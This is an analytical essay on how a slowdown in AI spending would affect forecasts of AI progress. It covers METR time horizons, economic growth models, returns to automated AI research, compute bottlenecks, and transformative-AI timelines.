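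Since late 2024, developers have let AI models compute for much longer before they answer. Whitfill and colleagues leave out both this compute and its effect on the horizon. If longer thinking produced much of the horizon's recent growth, a spending ceiling would limit this source of progress too.

Even so, proportionality now looks doubtful as a description of the past two years. The horizon's growth rate has more than doubled without a matching change in compute growth, so other factors must matter more than they do in the model. Slower compute growth would still slow progress, because training compute affects the horizon directly.

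### What the faster trend means for a slowdown

A 4-month doubling time is also hard to reconcile with the other numbers in the example. If compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold each year, a γ of 0.454 gives a doubling time of 7.4 months, close to METR's long-run trend. Something else must have changed to shorten it to 4 months, and the effect of a spending ceiling depends on what that was.

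| Reason for faster growth | Doubling time before the ceiling | After it, if algorithms keep their pace | After it, if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary gain that runs out | 7 months | 12 months | 32 months |
| Compute became more effective (γ rose to 0.84) | 4 months | 7 months | 18 months |
| Algorithms and training methods improved faster | 4 months | 5 months | 18 months |

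Reinforcement learning could have sped up progress temporarily. When it used only a small part of training compute, labs could scale it up quickly without making the whole training run much more expensive. They can't do this once it takes up a large share. This explanation fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly where reinforcement learning works best.

If better methods explain the change, algorithms and training together must be improving about 24-fold a year. Compute growth would then be a fairly small part of the total, and losing most of it would lengthen doubling times only from 4 months to 5.

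METR's tasks may no longer be long enough to decide between these explanations. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure.

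### Is the 2033 forecast out of date?

Whitfill and colleagues present their forecast mainly as an illustration, and OpenAI's spending since then suggests that the projection behind it was too low. The Information reported a computing cost of $350 billion in its headline. If that covers 2025 to 2030, OpenAI's $16 billion in 2025 and $50 billion in 2026 leave $284 billion for the last four years, or $71 billion a year, so spending would have to level off almost immediately. But OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, at least five times what it used at the end of 2025.

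Higher spending now does not by itself change the delays, which depend on how fast compute grows after 2028. If OpenAI postponed its slowdown by a year, capability would double another 1.7 times at the old pace of once every 7 months. Each of those doublings would take about a year less than in the forecast, so later milestones would arrive about 1.7 years sooner.

The recent pace of progress changes the forecast more. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 was five doublings short of a working month. At 4 months per doubling, models would reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. They would reach 80 percent reliability about 7 months later, in early 2028. A slowdown in 2028 would then delay neither milestone, and would mainly affect tasks that take people many months or years.

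## Could AI raise its own spending limit, or make it matter less?

AI could raise the limit on its own funding by making the whole economy grow faster, or by earning money that employers now pay as wages. It could also make the limit matter less by doing AI research, if that let developers improve their models with less new compute.

### Would faster economic growth be enough?

At a constant share of world output, AI spending can grow only as fast as output does. Output would have to grow 70 percent a year to keep spending growing 1.7 times a year. Even extraordinary output growth of 23 percent a year would help only a little. If each dollar bought 30 percent more compute every year, newly bought compute would grow 1.6 times a year, compared with 1.37 times at 5 percent output growth and about 2.2 times during the boom. Output growth of 23 percent would also delay the ceiling. AI spending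 growing 1.7 times a year would reach 5 percent of world output in five years instead of 3.3.

The 23 percent figure is the default prediction for 2027 in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links AI investment, automation and growth. In GATE, investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms. Part of the compute trains AI models, which can do more of the economy's tasks when trained with more compute. The rest runs "digital workers", which produce output together with people, machines and natural resources. Some of the extra output is then reinvested in AI.

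Growth accelerates in GATE because companies can add digital workers much faster than the human population grows. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. They also ran a more cautious version, in which investors are unsure how much AI can automate, developers capture only part of the benefits, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. But they consider the model's default prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

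GATE's results for investment are more extreme. In the default simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of gross world product. The main reason is that employers worldwide pay roughly $50 trillion a year for labour, and AI that could do every job would capture much of that money. If it captured all of it, bringing full automation forward by six months would be worth $25 trillion. If full automation were ten years away and investors discounted future income by 10 percent a year, it would have to arrive nearly 16 months sooner to justify the same investment.

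In the model, an imaginary planner makes this decision to make households as well off as possible, while real investors need a profit. That difference doesn't explain the result, because Potlogea and Ho found that optimal investment barely changed when developers captured only part of the benefits. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks reduced optimal investment to about 15 percent of world output, which is still about fifteen times the share in 2026.

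Epoch AI itself calls the immediate jump in investment unrealistic, and attributes it partly to the model's assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. Potlogea and Ho add that the model leaves out slow adoption and market power, and that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes. They cannot say which omission matters most, and they concede that investors may see flaws in the model. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

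That evidence is weak, because GATE assumes that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate every task. The model does show that expectations can raise the spending limit before revenue does. Investors who were certain of full automation could reasonably spend more than 10 percent of world output on AI while it still earned very little.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a test of whether growth alone could keep AI progress accelerating. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points. If compute spending is a constant share of output, more capability raises output, which pays for more compute, which raises capability again. This loop accelerates by itself only if each extra point raises output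 by at least about 1/6.5, or 15 percent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so at 15 percent a point the world economy would have had to grow about tenfold between the two, and it has grown far less than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three.

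The loop is much stronger for a single company, whose output is its revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in a year. But AI revenue can grow that fast only while it is small compared with the economy.

### How much of the world's wages could AI earn?

The $50 trillion that employers pay for labour is a rough upper bound on what AI could earn by replacing people. In August 2026, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was about 0.2 percent of that. The table shows how much AI would have to earn to sustain each level of capex, using the earlier estimate that each dollar of yearly capex requires $2.50 of revenue.

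| Capex as a share of world output | Revenue required | Compared with world labour pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6 trillion | 12% |
| 5% | $15 trillion | 30% |
| 10% | $30 trillion | 60% |
| 17% | $50 trillion | 100% |

Even if AI companies earned as much as all the world's workers do now, they could sustain capital spending of only about 17 percent of world output. Davidson's higher estimate of wages, 60 percent of GDP, would raise this to 24 percent. AI might also do work that nobody pays for today, so spending could go higher.

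Competition could keep revenue far below these amounts. Suppose an employer pays $50,000 a year for a job that AI could do with $5,000 of computing, including a normal return for the owner of the chips. A single supplier could charge almost $50,000, but several equally good suppliers would undercut one another until the price was close to $5,000, and customers would save about $45,000. If all paid work were like this, AI suppliers would earn $5 trillion, enough to sustain capex at only 1.7 percent of world output.

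Customers would use more AI at the lower price, but perhaps not enough to make up for it. GATE's default setting for how easily one task can replace another (a substitution parameter of −0.65) implies that a tenfold fall in the price of automated tasks raises their use about fourfold relative to other tasks. Spending on automated tasks would then fall by about 60 percent relative to spending on other tasks. AI's share of spending could still rise, but only if AI took over new tasks faster than the old ones became cheap.

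There is some evidence that customers already keep most of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain much more than the companies earn.

Prices would fall less if chips were scarce. AI companies would bid up chip rents until computing cost nearly as much as the work was worth, and the owners and makers of chips would collect the money. AI spending could then reach a high share of output despite competition among AI companies, but each dollar would buy less compute and so add less to AI progress.

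### When would AI research speed itself up?

Developers would need less new compute if algorithms improved faster. In the earlier example, a lab's compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.35-fold a year while algorithms improve threefold a year. To keep effective compute growing as fast as before, algorithms would have to improve about ninefold a year (4 × 3 / 1.35). That is double the present pace, or a threefold improvement every six months instead of every year. AI could therefore offset a spending ceiling without causing an explosion in research, but the doubled pace would have to last.

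Whether it could last depends on the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, start from the same equation as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, but replace experimental compute with research effort of all kinds, *R*. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is then proportional to R^λ / A^β.

Suppose AI does all the research and *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

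The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. If it is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. If it is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of AI researchers, so the speed-up fades.

Ho and Whitfill estimated this ratio in two ways. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges included values below 1. Paper counts also miss ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision.

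Their other estimate uses OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. In logarithms, compute spending grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85, while algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, the returns are:

**λ/β = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95**

This estimate is so close to 1 that a small error could change whether it is above or below 1, and some of the errors could be large. It leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI benefits from. That research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own, so including it would raise the estimated returns.

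### Can AI researchers manage without more compute?

Both estimates apply when labour and compute grow together. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but the compute for experiments stayed the same, only labour's contribution to research effort would grow. Ho and Whitfill give labour a third of the weight, so the returns fall from 0.95 to about 0.3. With this correction, all their estimates are below 1.

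Experiments may be especially important for the most valuable ideas. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago research in which the algorithms that helped most at large scale also took the most compute to find and validate.

The objection is stronger still if extra researchers cannot fully replace missing compute. Economists often describe such cases with this formula, given here with equal weights for compute *K* and labour *L*:

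**speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

When ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the speed approaches a maximum of 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

A maximum speed also limits the total progress AI researchers could add. Suppose research permanently ran at the maximum speed for its compute, with λ equal to 1 and λ/β equal to 0.95. Algorithmic efficiency would grow faster for a while, then stay at a fixed multiple of what it would otherwise have been. The last column gives this lead in years of progress at today's threefold rate.

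| ρ | Maximum speed, compared with today | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 0.6 years |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 1.5 years |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 3 years |
| −0.15 | 102 times | 4 years |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 6 years |

Economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, and one for US manufacturing is about −0.4. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that these values are weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise to use whatever they have most of.

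Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each research experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's compute over the past ten years, so labs have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This counts against a possible objection that only experiments of that size matter.

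He also thinks a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible, so he guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. This is the weakest part of his case because it rests on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40 percent, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

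Cheaper experiments would not help if better algorithms worked only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* is larger than *T*, better algorithms add nothing, and capability grows only as fast as *T*². If compute growth then fell from fourfold to 1.35-fold a year, the logarithm of capability would grow 4.6 times more slowly, however good the AI researchers were. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this, but experiments by Gundlach and co-authors suggest that they still depend on it.

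Nobody has directly measured how far labour can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies could run that test at the scale of the best models.

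### How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates into a single condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

**returns to research × research effort gained per point × 6.5 > 1**

They assume the returns to research are 1, so each extra point on the capabilities index must raise research effort by more than 15 percent. The threshold is the same as in the loop through economic output because they also assume that better algorithms raise capability just as extra compute does.

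To see how close AI is to that threshold, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is about 9 percent a point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

Even 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain. Also, quadrupling the engineers' productivity does not quadruple total research effort. If labour has a third of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, research effort rose by only about 3 percent per point.

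Newer evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, where employees using the company's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That is double the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If labour has a weight of one third, a 12-fold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. This is roughly consistent with the 1.9-fold speed-up METR measured. However, the productivity figures come from interviews and informal polls.

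Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its September 2026 system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI. In its prospectus, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks METR's results show that Anthropic has already crossed it.

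In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he adds that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

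The division of labour is similar in OpenAI's data. Without help, its agents complete 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35 percent of those to launch runs and 25 percent of those to write code for running models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights.

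OpenAI warns that its agents' rising success rates may partly reflect which tasks researchers choose to give them. Naam's finding that progress is slow at 80 percent reliability also still holds.

Some of the recent speed-up could be temporary. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that if code already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI could at most double its speed. Lorica also notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. AI could become much better at such tasks without becoming much more valuable to most customers, so such progress might do little to raise the spending limit.

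AI agents that do research also need compute to run. OpenAI's average researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. That would be $600,000 a year over 250 working days, though running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price. If a lab's compute no longer grew quickly, these agents would increasingly compete for chips with experiments, training runs and paying customers.

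METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but it was studying a company whose compute spending had grown almost fourfold in a year. We therefore can't tell from its finding how well AI research would do if compute grew much more slowly. If the whole 1.9-fold speed-up came from better algorithms and training methods, and these kept improving at the same pace under a spending ceiling, progress would still be about 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025. Under the same assumptions, METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speed-up would put progress back at roughly its old pace. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, even the 1.9-fold speed-up would leave progress at about 40 percent of the old pace.

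## What does a spending slowdown do to forecasts of transformative AI?

Nobody knows how much effective compute is needed to build transformative AI, meaning AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. Estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. If the requirement could lie anywhere in that range, developers are most likely to reach it in the years when effective compute is growing fastest. A spending slowdown would therefore leave an unusually large share of the probability in the few years before it and spread the rest thinly over the following decades.

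### A 10 percent chance per factor of ten

Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI, if earlier increases have not. When effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, developers cross log₁₀ *g* factors of ten in a year, so the chance for that year is:

**yearly chance = 1 − 0.9^(log₁₀ g)**

If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, *g* is 12 and the yearly chance is about 11 percent. Once AI spending stops rising as a share of world output, a lab's compute grows only about 1.35 times a year. The yearly chance falls to about 6 percent if algorithms keep improving threefold a year (*g* = 4.05), and to about 2 percent if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth (*g* = 1.71).

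If spending grows 1.7 times a year until it reaches a ceiling of 5 percent of world output, the slowdown comes at the end of 2029. In this scenario, transformative AI has a 29 percent chance of arriving in the years 2027 to 2029. The chance that it arrives in the following three years is 12 percent if algorithms keep improving at the same pace and 5 percent if they don't. In the slower case, there is a 43 percent chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2049.

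The effect on a forecaster's median, the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent, depends on how hard they think the problem is.

| Chance per factor of ten | Median without a slowdown | With one, if algorithms keep their pace | With one, if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 10% | 2033 | 2035 | 2044 |
| 5% | 2039 | 2046 | 2073 |

The slowdown doesn't change the median for someone who gives each factor of ten a 20 percent chance, because they reach it just before growth slows. Someone who gives each factor 5 percent is only a quarter of the way to their median at that point, and the slowdown delays it by 7 or 34 years. The dates in the last column are somewhat too late, because algorithmic progress would probably take several years to slow fully.

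A constant 10 percent is also a simplification. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Matthew Barnett centres his estimate on 10^32 operations with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three factors of ten. A bell curve that wide gives any single factor of ten at most a 13 percent chance of success. But if developers passed 10^32 operations without success, the chance for the next factor of ten would be 26 percent. A forecaster with this curve should expect a shorter tail than the table implies.

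Forecasts can depend as much on how fast compute grows as on how much transformative AI requires. A commenter compared Barnett's forecast with a version of Davidson's model in which the median requirement was 10^31 operations. That version gave a 28 percent chance of full automation before 2030, while Barnett gave transformative AI only 2 percent. If compute grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold difference in the requirement adds less than a year, so most of the gap must come from something else, such as different definitions or growth assumptions.

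### Who has made the argument

Cotra's 2020 forecast already included what is needed to estimate the effect of a spending slowdown: a range of possible compute requirements and a cap on spending. The slowdown at the cap was fairly mild because spending had been growing by a factor of only about 1.3 a year before reaching it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument explicitly in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He had once thought it unreasonable to put so much of the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the 2020s, but changed his mind after deciding that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over factors of ten in effective compute instead of over years. Moore's law at its best produced only 1 to 1.5 factors of ten per decade, and he expected more than ten in the 2020s. If each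 factor of ten brings a 10 percent chance of AGI, the chance over a decade is 10–15 percent at the pace of Moore's law and 65 percent at Aschenbrenner's.

Aschenbrenner expected several one-time gains to run out by the early 2030s. Clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion would be close to the most that companies could afford. Chip designers would have finished specialising their chips for AI and moving to shorter number formats. Algorithmic progress would slow because most of the best scientists would already be working on AI, though he considered this the hardest part to predict. He accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the median date for AGI, but thought the most likely year should fall around the end of this decade.

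His forecast that effective compute would grow by about five factors of ten in the four years after GPT-4 has held up fairly well. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used about 25 times as much training compute. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress a year, that is growth of 1.1 factors of ten a year, compared with the 1.25 he expected.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (April 2025) that the world would probably either get AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly. His autumn 2026 update for 80,000 Hours, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, places the turning point between 2028 and 2032.

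Todd thinks chips may limit growth even if the money is available. AI already uses about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips. Once AI chip production doubles again, further growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. He thinks ASML might be able to support only 20 percent annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips improving 30 percent a year, compute would grow by about 50 percent a year.

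He estimates that two years of progress at the old pace would then take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also grew much more slowly. The earlier formula for doubling times gives a similar range. If annual compute growth falls from 4x to 1.5x, the same progress takes 3.3 years if algorithmic progress continues at its current rate, and 6.8 years if it slows in proportion to compute growth.

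Vladimir Nesov estimated how long the slow period could last in *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from spring 2025. He calculated that the compute of frontier training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. At those rates, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he found just plausible. It would cost $770 billion in 2030, which he did not expect anyone to pay unless AI had become far more capable. Training compute would rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If spending then stayed flat and price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold rise would take until about 2050.

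In the comments on the post, Nesov brought that date forward to 2045 because the largest companies would probably keep growing. His precedent was the dot-com boom, whose largest projects cost $19–26 billion in today's money. Twenty-five years later, hyperscalers could afford three to four times as much per year. If spending grew about 10 percent a year, compute would grow by a factor of about 1.55 a year. In the example with a 10 percent chance per factor of ten, the yearly chance after the slowdown would then be about 7 or 3.5 percent, instead of 6 or 2 percent.

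Nesov did not consider this outcome especially likely. It depended on the assumption that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities models already have, and would not create new ones as developers scaled it up. In spring 2025 he saw no public evidence that more than a modest amount of this training helped, and he cited a paper suggesting that it might not. Reasoning models have improved rapidly since then, which makes that assumption look less plausible.

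In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he also gives a less abrupt schedule for model size. He estimates that models with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were practical in 2025 and models with 20 trillion in 2026. He expects 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold step takes twice as long as the last, so if every step had a 10 percent chance of success, the yearly chance would fall from 10 percent to 5 and then to less than 3.

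### How current forecasts treat slower compute growth

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates became slightly earlier again in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November it published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

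The August forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate pauses and regulation. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that growth in compute and staff slows over time in its model, which spreads the later part of the forecast over more years. It adds that its forecasters might become less certain if AI took longer than they expected.

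This slowdown has little effect on the group's central forecast. When the group rebuilt its model at the end of 2025, its median date for a superhuman coder became about five years later, but slower growth in the leading lab's compute and staff explained only about one of those years. Kokotajlo's median then became more than a year earlier within three months, so new evidence about capabilities has changed his forecast at least as much as the slowdown did.

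The group's expectations for compute have also fallen. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) modelled what the chip supply chain could deliver for the *AI 2027* scenario and predicted 435 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts somewhat less, in line with newer work by the AI Futures Project. In its forecast, yearly growth falls from 3.4-fold historically to 2.2-fold today and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because lithography machines are scarce. The 2.2-fold figure may be too low, since Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold growth in the most recent year. If these growth rates refer to gigawatts, more efficient chips would also make compute grow faster than they suggest.

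Whitfill and colleagues model slower spending more directly. They find a four-year delay for one-month tasks, which is much larger than the effect in the AI Futures model, partly because they assume AI does not speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project expects that speedup to happen before compute growth has slowed much.

Todd's forecast falls between one in which the yearly chance of transformative AI peaks sharply and one in which it stays constant. Writing for 80,000 Hours, he gives 40 percent to transformative effects within the next few years, 30 percent to a slower path that still arrives before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else, though he says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If the fast scenario covers 2027 to 2029, its yearly chance is about 16 percent. For 2030 to 2035, the yearly chance is about 11 percent, given that transformative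 AI has not arrived earlier. He therefore expects a much smaller drop in the yearly chance than the worked example gives, perhaps because he thinks transformative AI would already be close by then.

### Does the chance really depend on scale?

The argument assumes that transformative AI arrives when effective compute passes some threshold. But its arrival might instead depend on a missing idea, such as a way for models to keep learning while they work. Suppose each researcher has the same small chance of finding that idea every year. The overall chance of finding it in a given year would then depend on the number of researchers, not on how fast that number was growing. That chance would be highest after the boom, when labs had the most staff and compute, and it would stay high.

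Todd claims that powerful AI is most likely to appear while compute and research staff are growing fastest. This holds only if each discovery makes the next one harder, which is a reasonable assumption for many small improvements but may not hold for a single breakthrough. By his rough count, advances as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer have arrived about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of another in any given year is about 10 percent, whatever happens to spending.

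Still, researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the University of Chicago research mentioned earlier suggests that the most valuable ideas need the most. Lower spending would probably also reduce the number of researchers. The need for new ideas therefore weakens the case for an early peak but doesn't eliminate it.

Another objection is that the threshold may already be close. If AI can automate most AI research by 2028, a ceiling that takes effect in 2029 comes too late to prevent it. The early peak remains, but it depends more on how capable AI already is than on the pace of spending. Automated research could also raise the yearly chance after the slowdown, returning it to 11 percent if algorithmic progress reached the ninefold yearly rate needed to offset the ceiling.

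Developers could also keep improving AI for a while by using their existing compute better. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because labs need time to learn how to use much larger training runs. The commenter guesses with low confidence that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If such a delay kept effective compute growing 12-fold for two more years, the medians in the 10 percent row would move from 2035 to 2033, and from 2044 to 2037.

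Letting a model think for longer can also get more from existing chips. 80,000 Hours suggests that a user might pay 100,000 times as much for an answer to get capabilities about two years early. That could be worthwhile for an important scientific problem, but few tasks are worth such a price, so it would not bring those capabilities to the whole economy.

Other considerations would make the tail longer. If each factor of ten in compute now adds less capability than before, as Ord argues, the chance of transformative AI per factor of ten should also fall. Another commenter on Nesov's post doubts that price-performance would keep improving, because chip designers' revenue would no longer be growing to pay for research. If price-performance stopped improving, compute would grow only as fast as the economy, about 5 percent a year. The yearly chance in the example would then be about 5 percent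 if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and 0.4 percent if their improvement slowed in proportion to compute growth.
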